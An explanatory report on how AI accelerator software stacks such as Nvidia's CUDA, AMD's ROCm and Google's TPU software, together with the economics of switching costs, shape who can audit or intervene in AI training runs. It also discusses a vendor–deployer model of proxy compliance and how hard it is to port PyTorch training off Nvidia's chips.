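# How accelerator software lock-in shapes who can audit and intervene in AI training

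## What is an accelerator software stack, and where can an overseer look or act in it?

Companies train large AI models on accelerators, chips built for the many multiplications and additions that training requires. The most widely used are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. AMD sells competing GPUs, Google designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon has a chip called Trainium. Researchers almost never program these chips directly. They use a software stack, which consists of a framework in which they describe the model, a compiler and libraries that turn the description into instructions, a driver that connects the host computer to the chip, and firmware that starts and manages the chip. On Nvidia hardware, the middle of the stack is CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary platform, which dates from 2007.

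The stack matters for AI governance because people measure and control training through it. An overseer, meaning anyone who checks or constrains training, could be a lab's own safety team, an outside auditor, the cloud company that runs the machines, the chipmaker or a government. Each reaches a training run through some layer of the stack, and different parties control different layers.

### Auditing, intervening and the kinds of oversight work

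Auditing means obtaining evidence about a training run or the hardware it uses, and intervening means changing, slowing, restricting or stopping the run. Someone who can do one cannot necessarily do the other. A cloud operator can cut the power to a rack of servers without learning anything about the model on them, while a researcher with a copy of the model's weights can study the model but may have no way to halt the run that produced it.

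Oversight work comes in three broad kinds. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, using its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input). Some interpretability work only reads these numbers, while some overwrites an activation to see how the output changes. Monitoring means watching a run while it happens, through the model's error rate and outputs or through the load and temperature of the machines. Hardware governance uses the chips for verification or control, for instance to locate an accelerator, to estimate how much computing a company has done, or to prevent a chip from working without a licence.

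Whether a tool can run on a given chip is a separate matter from who has the authority to run it there. An auditor may have software that works on an Nvidia H100 but no right to install it in the lab's data centre, and a regulator may have all the legal authority it needs when nobody has written the tool for the lab's chips.

### The layers, from framework to silicon

In accelerator programming, a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on the host computer, and "kernel modules" are pieces of code that plug into it. Below, "kernel" alone always means the small program on the accelerator.

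The table describes the stack on an Nvidia machine.

| Layer | What it does | Is the source open? | Who can change it | What an overseer could read or alter there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (PyTorch, JAX) | Expresses the model as operations on arrays; works out gradients | Yes | Whoever runs the training code | Read or alter weights, activations, gradients, training data |
| Compiler and kernel language (XLA, Triton, CUDA C++) | Turns operations into kernels | XLA and Triton yes; Nvidia's final step to machine code no | The lab, down to that final step | Read which operations run and in what order; add checks to a kernel |
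| Maths libraries (cuBLAS, cuDNN) | Supply fast ready-made kernels | No | Nvidia; a lab can swap in its own kernel | Read inputs, outputs and timing, though not the method |
| Communication library (NCCL) | Moves and sums data across accelerators | Yes | Whoever runs the job | Read the size, timing and content of transfers; block or log them |
| Runtime and user-mode driver | Loads kernels, requests memory, submits work | No | Nvidia | Read a record of calls, by intercepting them from outside |
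| Linux kernel modules | Set up memory and connect the chip to the host | Yes | Whoever administers the machine | Read which processes use the chip; deny them access |
| Firmware | Starts the chip, manages its resources and power | No | Nvidia, which signs it | Read telemetry; change the settings that Nvidia offers |
| Silicon and keys | Do the arithmetic; check signatures; prove identity | No | Nobody, after manufacture | Read the chip's identity; measure its power draw from outside |

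Open and closed layers alternate down the stack. Nvidia's *Intro to CUDA Tile* slides (2026) place PyTorch and JAX at the top, the maths libraries beneath them, and two intermediate languages, PTX and the newer Tile IR, just above the finished machine code. Triton, an open-source language that lets researchers write GPU kernels without knowing CUDA, produces PTX (Nvidia, *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton*). Nvidia's closed tools then translate the PTX into machine code. In *CUDA is the incumbent, but is it any good?* (2025), Chris Lattner, whose company Modular sells a rival to CUDA, complains that PTX is only partially documented and changes between chip generations. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the complaint matters for oversight because someone who wants to know exactly what a kernel does on the chip has to trust or reverse-engineer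 that last translation.

Code can also be open without giving outsiders control over the official version. Nvidia's *CUDA Tile IR* has a permissive licence, so anyone may read, copy and modify the code. But Nvidia accepts no outside contributions, and compiling Tile IR to machine code requires either the driver or a tool from the CUDA Toolkit. An auditor can therefore inspect the language and build on it, but cannot get a monitoring feature into the version everyone else installs.

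### What Nvidia opened in its driver, and what it kept closed

Nvidia has open-sourced only the part of its driver that plugs into the Linux kernel. Nvidia's driver README lists five modules: the core module, one for managing memory shared between CPU and GPU, one that lets other devices such as network cards reach GPU memory directly, and two for displays and graphics. Nvidia first published the source in May 2022 and made the open modules the default two years later, according to *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024). Blackwell and later chips work only with the open modules.

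Everything above the open modules in the driver stayed closed. Nvidia said in its original announcement that the user-mode driver, which includes CUDA, would continue to ship as prebuilt binaries. All parts of the driver must come from the same release, so a lab that modifies the open modules has to redo the work for each new version. Outsiders may submit patches, which Nvidia reviews and may include in a later release.

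The division limits what an overseer can learn from the open code. The Linux modules set up memory and channels to the chip, then the closed user-mode driver sends most kernel launches to the chip directly. Someone who reads or rewrites the modules can see, for example, that a process holds 70 gigabytes of GPU memory, and can deny it more memory, but does not get a running list of what the process computes.

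Much of the driver's work has moved onto the chip. Since the Turing generation of 2018, Nvidia's GPUs have contained a small extra processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), which handles initialisation and management. The commit message quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* describes a driver split between the host CPU and the GSP. The GSP's part ships only as binaries. The open modules need the GSP, and according to an older Nvidia README, they do not support earlier chips because those chips lack one. So Nvidia published the host's part of the driver after moving important functions into firmware that outsiders can neither read nor replace.

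Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), a team from IBM Research and Ohio State University, ran into each of these boundaries in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They wanted to check the security of confidential computing on the H100, a mode that keeps a customer's data secret even from the owner of the machine. In the open Linux modules, they added their own logging and followed each call to its destination on the chip. For the closed CUDA runtime and user-mode driver, they loaded modified libraries in front of the originals and watched events indirectly. They could observe nothing directly inside the chip, so they inferred what each security processor does from intercepted messages and the wording of patents. Some basic facts stayed unclear even though the team had full control of the machine. For example, attestation (the chip's signed statement about its own identity and firmware) is handled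 by one of the chip's processors according to a conference talk, and by another according to the patents. The team concluded that the difference does not affect security, since both processors sit inside the trusted boundary.

Firmware is more tightly closed than the libraries because the chip itself enforces the restriction. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, a dedicated security processor starts from read-only memory, checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and boots it. That firmware then verifies and loads the GSP's code. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this sequence, along with a set of configuration "knobs" that software can query and change without new firmware. These include confidential computing mode and the settings of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. An operator can intervene by changing these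 settings, but only Nvidia can add new ones. At the lowest level, Gu and colleagues report, a unique identity key sits in fuses that Nvidia burns during manufacture, and only one security processor can read it.

How well a restriction holds depends on which layer of the stack enforces it. A rule in the host driver binds an operator only until the operator installs a different driver. One such driver, nvdriver, appeared in the past few weeks as an unofficial replacement for Nvidia's core Linux module, written with AI-assisted reverse engineering. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) reports that it lifts limits on direct transfers between consumer GPUs, on video encoding and on some forms of virtualisation. It is still experimental. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?* found at the start of December that only the V100, a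 chip from 2017, had been thoroughly tested on real hardware, and that the firmware never started on some newer cards. nvdriver still needs Nvidia's closed CUDA libraries and firmware, and it does not bypass the signature check on that firmware.

### AMD's and Google's stacks

AMD's equivalent of CUDA is ROCm, which reached version 10.1.0 in October 2026. Its maths and communication libraries are open source, and AMD's driver is part of the main Linux kernel. In 2024, Phoronix's *AMD Says They'll Be Open-Sourcing More Of Their GPU Software Stack* described the stack as "rather open", with firmware the main exception. That year, the start-up Tiny Corp ran into faults in the firmware that schedules work on AMD's GPUs, which led to calls for AMD to release the source code. AMD published a 54-page manual instead, according to Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation*.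 AMD is therefore much more open than Nvidia in the middle of the stack but fairly similar at the bottom. A researcher can read AMD's matrix multiplication kernel, but a government that wants different firmware on either company's chips would have to ask the manufacturer.

Google's TPU software is partly open and partly closed. JAX and most of the XLA compiler are open source, and a researcher can read activations on a TPU with much the same code as on a GPU. The TPU runtime and the part of the compiler that targets the TPU come in a closed binary library called libtpu. Google also designs the chips, operates most of the data centres where they run, and trains its own Gemini models on them. TPUs don't use CUDA, but these combined roles can give Google more authority over them than Nvidia has over a GPU it has sold.

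### One training step, from top to bottom

Large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which lets every token (a word or piece of a word) draw on earlier ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For example, an accelerator might be working on 8,192 tokens, each represented as 8,192 numbers. These numbers form a matrix X, and the first multiplication in the feed-forward block multiplies X by a weight matrix W of 8,192 by 32,768 to get Y = XW.

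In the framework, this is one line of code, and each quantity in it has a name. A few more lines can save X or Y to disk, or overwrite part of Y before the model continues. After the model makes its predictions, the framework computes the error L and works backwards. For this operation, it starts with the gradient G = ∂L/∂Y, which is how much the error would change with each entry of Y. From G it computes the gradient for the weights, ∂L/∂W = XᵀG, and the gradient to pass to the previous operation, ∂L/∂X = GWᵀ. In the simplest form of training, the weights then become W − η ∂L/∂W, where η is a small step size. A person with access at this level can read or change any of these quantities.

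To save time, the compiler often fuses several operations into one kernel, so Y goes straight into the next calculation and never reaches the chip's main memory. In the best-known case, attention, fast kernels never store the full table of scores between tokens, which here would have 8,192 by 8,192 entries for each attention head. A researcher who wants the table has to compute it again or accept a slower run.

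cuBLAS receives two memory addresses and some dimensions, without the names used higher in the stack, and selects a kernel. The forward multiplication takes 2 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 32,768 operations, about 4.4 trillion, and the two backward multiplications together take twice as many. A profiler (a tool that times each kernel) shows the kernel's name and how long it ran. An experienced engineer could guess from this that the job is a transformer and roughly how wide it is, but not what text it is training on.

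When accelerators each process their own batch of tokens, they have to combine their gradients before updating the weights. W has about 268 million entries at two bytes each, so in the simplest arrangement NCCL has to sum roughly 540 megabytes across the machines for this one matrix. This appears on the network as a burst of traffic at every training step.

Little information about the training run remains at the bottom of the stack. An H100 would need between four and five milliseconds for the forward multiplication at its rated peak, during which its power draw rises towards its limit of 700 watts. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, collects power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and hardware errors, none of which contains a token, a weight or a gradient. Its agent, the open-source program that customers install on each server, is read-only,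 so it can be used for auditing but not for intervening.

An overseer who moves down the stack gives up detail and gains some independence from the lab. Activations and gradients provide the most detailed evidence, but the lab wrote the code that records them and can edit it, so a dishonest lab could falsify the logs. Power readings provide far less information about the model but are harder for the lab to forge, particularly if someone else owns the building. Readings from the chip's own sensors still require trust in the chipmaker.

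### Two claims and a rival explanation

The worry about CUDA is that a dominant closed stack concentrates the ability to oversee training. Toolmakers write for Nvidia first because it has the most users, and Lattner argues that only large organisations have the resources to maintain separate versions for other chips. Anyone who wants better telemetry, or a new control in the firmware, depends on Nvidia's willingness to build it.

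Open, portable software would not automatically spread the same ability to universities, auditors and governments, although people who make the previous claim usually add that it would. Open code might instead scatter the effort across many incompatible versions, and it lets operators remove checks as easily as overseers can add them.

A rival explanation is that chip software mostly doesn't determine who can audit or intervene in training. PyTorch and JAX are free, open and available on several makers' chips, and the most informative evidence is at the top of the stack. Outside researchers lack the weights of the leading models, the training data, and permission to run anything inside the lab's cluster. Labs decide whether to grant these things, and could still refuse if all of CUDA's code were public.

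If an auditor's success depends mainly on access, one with the weights and the lab's permission should do about equally well on Nvidia, AMD or Google hardware, and one without them should fail on all three. If it depends mainly on lock-in, two auditors with identical access should get noticeably different results on different chips. Which matters more could well vary by layer of the stack, since a lab can share its activations whenever it chooses but cannot sign Nvidia's firmware.

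## How do switching costs create lock-in, and on whom do they weigh most?

People who worry about CUDA lock-in assume that the switching costs of leaving Nvidia are high. A switching cost is whatever a user must spend or give up to move from one product to a rival. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) explains that it arises when a buyer makes an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. An AI lab makes such investments when its engineers write kernels in CUDA, learn to debug them, and build monitoring around Nvidia's telemetry (the measurements a chip reports about itself).

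A buyer gains from moving if

S₁/(1+r) + S₂/(1+r)² + … + S_T/(1+r)^T > F + L

Here S is the saving in each year, T is the number of years, and r is the discount rate, which makes later savings count for less. F is the one-off cost of moving, and L is the value of the complements that the buyer loses, such as a library that exists only for the old chip. A user is locked in when the inequality fails even though a cheaper or better product exists. T matters a lot for accelerators, which fall behind newer ones within a few years. At a discount rate of 10%, a saving of $1 million a year for three years is worth about $2.5 million today, so a lab would be right not to move if moving cost $2.7 million.

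### Bargains first, high prices later

Farrell and Klemperer (2006) set out the standard model in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*. Two identical sellers compete for one buyer, who needs one unit now and another later. A unit costs either seller c₁ to supply now and c₂ later, and changing sellers in between costs the buyer s. In the second period, the seller who lost the first sale can't profitably charge less than c₂, so the winner can charge almost c₂ + s and still keep the customer. Both sellers foresee this profit and compete for it at the start, which pushes the first price down to c₁ − s. Economists call this pattern of a low first price and a high second one "invest then harvest". If each unit costs 10 to supply and switching sellers costs 4, the buyer pays 6 and then 14.

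The buyer in this example pays 20 in total, the same as two units would cost with no switching cost, so lock-in doesn't automatically leave buyers worse off. Farrell and Klemperer think real markets usually do worse than this. Sellers may spend the expected profit on marketing instead of low prices, and buyers tend to buy too much while the price is low and too little afterwards. Also, when one customer's choice affects the next customer's, the people who pay the high price may not be the ones who got the low one. Overseers can be in this position, since an auditor who starts work in 2026 has to deal with whichever chips the labs chose years ago but got none of the inducements that persuaded the labs to choose them.

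When a seller has to charge everyone the same price, switching costs could in theory either raise or lower prices, because the seller can't offer bargains to new customers while charging existing ones more. Farrell and Klemperer write the seller's value as V_t = π_t + δV_{t+1}(σ_t), where π is current profit, σ is the current customer base and δ is the weight on the future. A higher price raises π but shrinks σ. In a fast-growing market the customer base is worth more, which pushes prices down. *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, by Cabral, finds that switching costs make competitive markets more competitive and uncompetitive markets less so, where a competitive market is one close to a duopoly of equals, or one whose sellers put great weight on future profits. The accelerator market is far from a duopoly of equals, which suggests higher prices, although its rapid growth favours lower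 ones.

Switching costs also affect who can enter the market. A seller with many captive customers tends to keep its price high. Klemperer points out that this lets a small newcomer win buyers who have not yet chosen a seller. A newcomer that needs large sales to survive has to pull customers away from the incumbent, which is much harder. Most chip start-ups need large sales because designing an advanced accelerator costs a great deal before the first sale.

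### Why one user's choice depends on another's

A switching cost ties a buyer's later purchases to earlier ones, while a network effect ties one user's choice to the choices of other users. Some network effects are direct, as with telephones, which are more useful when more people have them. CUDA's is mostly indirect. Because CUDA has many users, people write libraries and tools for it, and these make the platform better for everyone on it.

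Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro worked out much of the theory in the 1980s and early 1990s. People want to adopt what others will adopt, so a product can win because everyone expects it to. In one of their models, which Klemperer describes, buyers stay with a firm because they believe it could always produce the best product, so the firm never has to produce it. Katz and Shapiro also explained why large firms often prefer to be incompatible with their rivals. If products work together, a small firm's customers also benefit from the large network, and the large firm loses its advantage.

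Toolmakers tend to write for Nvidia first, and network effects reinforce this habit because each new tool makes Nvidia's chips more convenient for the next auditor. Auditors have even less freedom to choose a chip than ordinary buyers do, because a tool for a chip that no lab trains on is useless for auditing labs, however cheap the chip is.

### Do markets get stuck with the wrong product?

The best-known argument that switching costs create lock-in comes from David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. The United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and rival machines used other layouts. By the mid-1890s QWERTY was becoming the standard, just as better mechanisms were removing the jamming problem that had shaped its layout. David attributes this to touch typing, since employers bought machines that suited the available typists, and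 typists learned the layout of the available machines.

David names three conditions for this kind of lock-in: the parts of a system have to fit together, the system gets cheaper to use as more people adopt it, and people cannot easily reverse their investments. He also points out that typists could not cheaply retrain, so manufacturers, who could change keyboards cheaply, adapted the machines to them. Similarly, a rival chipmaker could try to make its chips accept CUDA-style code instead of asking programmers to rewrite it. Unlike QWERTY, which nobody owned, CUDA belongs to Nvidia.

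Brian Arthur generalised the argument with a numerical example, which Liebowitz and Margolis examine in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. The first person to adopt technology A gets a payoff of 10, and the first to adopt technology B gets 4. B improves faster with use and becomes the better choice once more than thirty people have adopted it. The first person picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second person, and each later person picks A for the same reason. B therefore never gets enough users for anyone to see the higher payoff it would have given.

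Liebowitz and Margolis reply that this happens only under narrow assumptions about what people know. If everyone knows the payoffs and expects a large market, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, A was an unlucky choice, but nobody could have made a better one. For the market to fail, they argue, somebody has to know that B is better and be unable to profit from it, for instance by buying the rights to B and subsidising its early users. They also complain that other economists conflate claims of different strength. It is easy to show that past choices affect present ones, and fairly easy to find choices that people later regretted, but neither shows that people are stuck with a mistake they could have avoided or could now profitably fix.

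The history of the video recorder shows that a head start can disappear quickly when a rival offers something people want. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but its small cassette held only an hour of recording at first. The rival format, VHS, used a larger cassette, and after RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, VHS took only months to outsell Betamax. The example is less relevant to a mature platform like CUDA, because few households in 1977 had a collection of tapes to abandon.

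The dispute over QWERTY never fully ended. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis consider the case for Dvorak highly problematic, and Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs. Without settling the dispute, Farrell and Klemperer use the example to estimate how much typists value compatibility. If QWERTY is 5% slower and typists spend a fifth of their working time typing, new typists who still choose to learn it must value compatibility at 1% of their earnings or more, even though most of them work at their own keyboard. Klemperer says that probably only a minority hold the broader view that network effects are rarely significant.

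CUDA may well be the best platform available, in which case most labs are right to stay with it, but even an excellent platform can make auditors dependent on one company. In Liebowitz and Margolis's solution to lock-in, somebody who knows of a better product can make money by organising the move to it. Buyers will pay for a faster chip, but it is less clear who would pay for one that is easier to audit, because much of the benefit goes to the public. So even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about price and speed, competition could still fail to make chips easier to audit.

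### What happened when regulators made switching easier

Some of the cleanest evidence on switching costs comes from telephone numbers. Until May 1993, when the regulator made toll-free 800 numbers portable, an American company that changed its toll-free provider had to give up its number, which it had often printed on stationery and advertisements. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* studied 219 AT&T contracts with large businesses from 1990 to 1994. Contracts without toll-free services served as a control group, because customers could always move those other services freely. Portability lowered toll-free prices by about 14% for the average customer, while prices in the control group did not change significantly. In theory, prices could have risen instead, because the market was growing fast and AT&T could not legally charge new and existing customers different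 prices.

Mobile numbers became portable across the United States in November 2003. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) found that average prices then fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. Because all the major markets changed at the same time, the study relies more than Viard's on comparing prices before and after. Customers also moved to better networks. Verizon, with the highest service quality, gained 1.3 percentage points of market share and AT&T, with the lowest, lost 4.2, although the two cut their prices by almost the same percentage. *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* (Cho, Ferreira and Telang, 2016) estimated that portability was worth €880 million a quarter to consumers in 15 European countries.

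There is less evidence on whether easier switching attracts new competitors. The studies by Viard and by Chen and colleagues mainly cover how established carriers changed their prices and how customers moved between them. Their results support the idea that easier switching would put pressure on Nvidia's prices, but not that it would bring in new chipmakers.

Cloud computing is a closer comparison, because cloud customers build software around one provider's services and may also have to pay egress fees to move their data out. In July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that technical and commercial barriers to switching harm competition between cloud providers. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, bans switching charges, including egress fees, from January 2027, so nobody can yet compare prices before and after the full ban. A similar law would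 only partly reduce CUDA lock-in, because developers who switched would still have to rewrite and test their kernels.

The telephone studies suggest that switching costs weigh most on large customers. AT&T cut its prices more on larger contracts, which Viard takes as a sign that large users were more locked in. Likewise, *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* reports that average prices fell by $0.50 a month for the plans with the fewest minutes, $3.30 for intermediate plans and $8.00 for large ones. In bank lending, switching costs seem to weigh more on small customers. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of Norwegian banks that estimated average switching costs at about 4% of the loan and found signs that they were larger for smaller customers.

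The difference likely arises because a company that relies heavily on its phone number has more advertisements to reprint and more callers to lose, while much of the paperwork for a loan is the same whatever its size. For accelerators, who bears the heaviest burden therefore depends on whether the cost of moving grows in proportion to the number of chips.

### An invented example: a lab and an auditor

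Suppose a rival's accelerators cost 20% less than Nvidia's and are otherwise just as good. An AI lab and an outside auditor each consider switching. Porting a tool, which means rewriting and testing it for the new chip, takes three engineer-months at $40,000 a month. All the numbers here are invented, and they leave out discounting and lost complements.

| | Lab | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips over the horizon | $1 billion | $1 million |
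| Saving at 20% | $200 million | $200,000 |
| Tools to port | 40 | 5 |
| Cost of porting | $4.8 million | $600,000 |
| Cost as a share of the saving | 2.4% | 300% |

Switching costs weigh most on small users, because porting a tool costs the same whether it will run on ten chips or a hundred thousand. If porting costs F in total and switching saves a fraction a of chip spending, switching is worthwhile only when that spending exceeds F/a. Suppose a lab has eight times as many tools to port as an auditor, but a thousand times the budget. If the auditor would have to spend more than $3 million on chips to recover its porting costs, the lab would have to spend more than $24 million. The lab switches because $24 million is a small part of its budget, while the auditor spends less than $3 million and stays locked in.

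Some switching costs grow with the number of chips. If less mature software wastes part of the new chips' performance, the lab bears that loss on every new chip. Let c be the fraction of the budget lost this way, so that moving saves money when (a − c)B > F. With c at 15%, the lab still saves $50 million and moves. With c at 20% or more, nobody moves, whatever their budget. The claim that lock-in binds small overseers harder therefore holds when the main obstacle is the work of porting, but is much weaker when the main obstacle is worse performance.

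The auditor's problem also differs from the one in the table, because the auditor has little reason to care about a discount on chips but needs its tools to work wherever the lab trains. Once the lab has moved, the auditor must pay the $600,000 or lose the ability to run those tools on the lab's new machines. The move saves the lab almost $200 million, but the auditor gets no saving to offset the $600,000.

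Several things could overturn this result. Someone else, such as a chipmaker trying to attract customers, might port the tools and give them away. Four auditors with the same five tools could split the work for $150,000 each, which is less than each would save by moving, although each would prefer to wait for the others to pay. Or the auditor could rent time on the lab's own hardware and use tools the lab has already ported. The auditor would then have little need to buy chips, but it would need the lab's permission and would have to trust software that the lab wrote.

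AI could also make porting much cheaper. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how AI agents now plan, write, test and revise software over many steps. If they reduced the work to less than one engineer-month per tool, the auditor's bill would fall below $200,000, and the auditor would gain from moving even on the terms in the table. The auditor would still have to check that each ported tool gives the right results, because one that runs without errors but records slightly wrong activations could be worse than no tool.

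Large buyers also have more bargaining power. Farrell and Klemperer explain that a large buyer may switch partly to create a second source of supply, which makes sellers compete harder for its future business. A lab with $1 billion to spend can do this, and may get a discount from Nvidia without switching. If Nvidia negotiates each price separately, small buyers don't share in that discount.

### Lock-in and the incentive to monitor

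Switching costs could affect oversight in another way, by making it less worthwhile to look for problems. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that sells an AI system and a deployer that uses it. The vendor chooses how easy the system is to audit, t, and how much effort to put into reducing harm, e. The deployer sees both and then chooses how closely to monitor the system, m. Harm occurs with probability θ − e, where θ is the risk if the vendor does nothing. Usable evidence emerges with probability

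p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

so it becomes more likely with either auditability or monitoring, and α and β set how much each contributes.

Evidence is valuable to the deployer because it gives recourse, such as compensation or a credible threat to leave. Without lock-in, the deployer can recover a fraction δ of its exposure to harm. With a switching cost of s, which is an index here and not a sum of money, the fraction falls to δ/(1+s). The deployer's payoff is

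V − I − c(m) − κ(θ − e)(1 − pδ/(1+s))

where V is the value of the system, I is the cost of integrating it, c(m) is the cost of monitoring and κ is the deployer's exposure to harm. As s rises, the last bracket depends less on p, and the deployer has less reason to pay for monitoring. The vendor then faces a smaller risk of a penalty and puts less effort into reducing harm. It also makes the system only as auditable as buyers require, since going further would cost money and create more evidence against it. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance: the vendor meets the visible requirement but reduces harm less than would be best for society.

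In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, θ is 0.6. With the switching cost, s, at 9, the deployer has a tenth of its normal recourse, and the probability of harm is 0.37. Lowering s to 1 restores half of the recourse and reduces the probability to 0.27. Solving the same equations with no switching cost gives about 0.21. An independent auditor has a larger effect. Burnat and Davidson add a term, Δ, for the vendor's exposure to audits it cannot control, and when Δ is above roughly 0.42, harm falls to zero at any level of lock-in. They chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data. They warn that an auditor without real independence or access would add very little to Δ.

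The model applies only partly to chips. In Burnat and Davidson's setting, one company makes the product that causes harm, controls much of the evidence and risks losing the customer. If Nvidia is the vendor and a lab is the deployer, the model fits harms the chip itself does to the lab, such as a firmware flaw that exposes the lab's model weights. A lab that can't easily switch vendors has less power to demand a fix or better logs, and it can't write its own replacement firmware.

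When the AI that a lab trains causes harm, the lab is the source of that harm, so better evidence from the chip would count against Nvidia's customer rather than Nvidia. A chipmaker might still offer no more auditability than buyers require, but because buyers don't want to be watched. Greater portability, by lowering switching costs, could then weaken oversight because it improves the lab's bargaining position. A lab that can switch easily can threaten to leave a chipmaker that adds monitoring it dislikes, and lock-in would make that threat less credible.

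Burnat and Davidson's result about independent audits applies better here, since a legal duty to admit auditors can bind a lab whichever chips it uses. But their model represents the strength of those audits as a single number, so it leaves out the cost of porting the auditor's tools to the lab's chips.

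## How hard is it to move AI training off Nvidia's software today?

Moving an ordinary PyTorch training job off Nvidia's chips became much easier in October 2026, when Google and Amazon both released software that lets PyTorch treat their accelerators as standard devices. A job that depends on hand-written CUDA kernels is still hard to move, though some of the largest labs did that work years ago.

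### How CUDA became the default

Before CUDA, scientists who wanted to calculate on a GPU had to rewrite their problem as a graphics task. CUDA let them write in a version of C instead. It also ran on ordinary gaming cards, so students could learn it on a home computer. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used CUDA and two gaming cards to train AlexNet, an image classifier that won a major competition by a wide margin. Nvidia released cuDNN, its library for neural networks, two years later, and the developers of the main AI frameworks built on it.

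The obvious alternative to CUDA was OpenCL, an open standard that Apple proposed and the Khronos Group, an industry consortium, published in December 2008. The same OpenCL program could run on chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, but it rarely ran fast on all of them, because fast matrix multiplication depends on details such as how much memory sits next to each part of the chip. New features had to go through a committee or appear as one company's extension, while Nvidia could add them to CUDA straight away. Lattner (2025), in *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?*, thinks OpenCL and Intel's newer open platform, oneAPI, failed to catch on in generative AI because both suited an earlier generation of GPU work and AI changed too quickly for them.

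Nvidia's lead over AMD was still growing in early 2026. ARPU's *The Wrong Nvidia Moat* reports that over six quarters, Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue rose from $30.8 billion to $62.3 billion and AMD's from $3.5 billion to $5.4 billion, which took the ratio from about 9 to 11.5. Sales figures overstate Nvidia's share of AI computing, though, because Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips or rent them out rather than sell them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia counted 5.9 million developers, including users of its other software tools.

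The CUDA licence restricts the use of translation layers, which let programs compiled for Nvidia's chips run on another company's. It forbids users to reverse-engineer, decompile or disassemble the output of Nvidia's tools "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". The clause became widely known in early 2024, when developers noticed it among the files that CUDA installs. It covers compiled output, so a lab can still compile its own source code for a different chip. Lattner objects to translation layers on technical grounds. Programmers write modern CUDA kernels around the matrix units and memory of particular Nvidia chips, and he argues that a translated kernel may run on other chips but will never run very well.

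AMD copied CUDA's programming interface. In AMD's version, HIP, most functions have the same name with a different prefix, and free tools convert CUDA source code to HIP automatically. Programmers still have to test the result. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's data-centre GPUs run them in groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 may compile without errors and then give wrong answers.

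### How much code survived a move in 2023

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) made the first large measurement of portability. They sampled functions from PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow (an older Google framework), including the ones programmers use most, and tested them on Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. On TPUs, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed partly or completely. On GPUs, 22% of the TensorFlow functions did. Of the PyTorch functions that worked on TPUs, 81% took more than ten times as long as they did on GPUs. JAX was far more portable than PyTorch or TensorFlow.

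The study timed functions one at a time, which puts a chip designed to run whole compiled programs at a disadvantage, so a complete model wouldn't necessarily slow down by the same factor. But the failures were still an obstacle for anyone with PyTorch code. Wheatley (2026), in *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold*, cites an estimate that developers create more than 85% of AI applications with PyTorch.

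Google introduced PyTorch/XLA in 2020 to run PyTorch code on TPUs. It recorded operations instead of running them immediately, then compiled the recording. Programmers had to mark which parts of their code to compile, and compilation could take a long time. PyTorch/XLA also assumed that every chip in a job ran identical code. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) points out that real training code often breaks this rule because one process does a little extra work for logging or analytics. Developers had to find and remove such differences, which is awkward for anyone who wants to monitor a run.

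TechInformed notes that, according to the PyTorch/XLA documentation, models would need "only minimal changes", but Reuters reported that many teams had to do significant extra engineering. Lee Howes, who leads engineering on Google's replacement for PyTorch/XLA, told The Stack that getting access to TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult". These past difficulties are a reason to look closely at what the new software covers.

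### How TorchTPU and TorchNeuron work

On 20 October 2026, Google open-sourced TorchTPU, which it had built with Meta, and Amazon released TorchNeuron as a public beta for its Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips. Both use PrivateUse1, a slot that PyTorch reserves for outside hardware. PyTorch's dispatcher checks which device holds the data for each operation and calls the code for that device. Once a chipmaker has registered its accelerator in the slot, the dispatcher can send operations to it just as it sends them to an Nvidia GPU.

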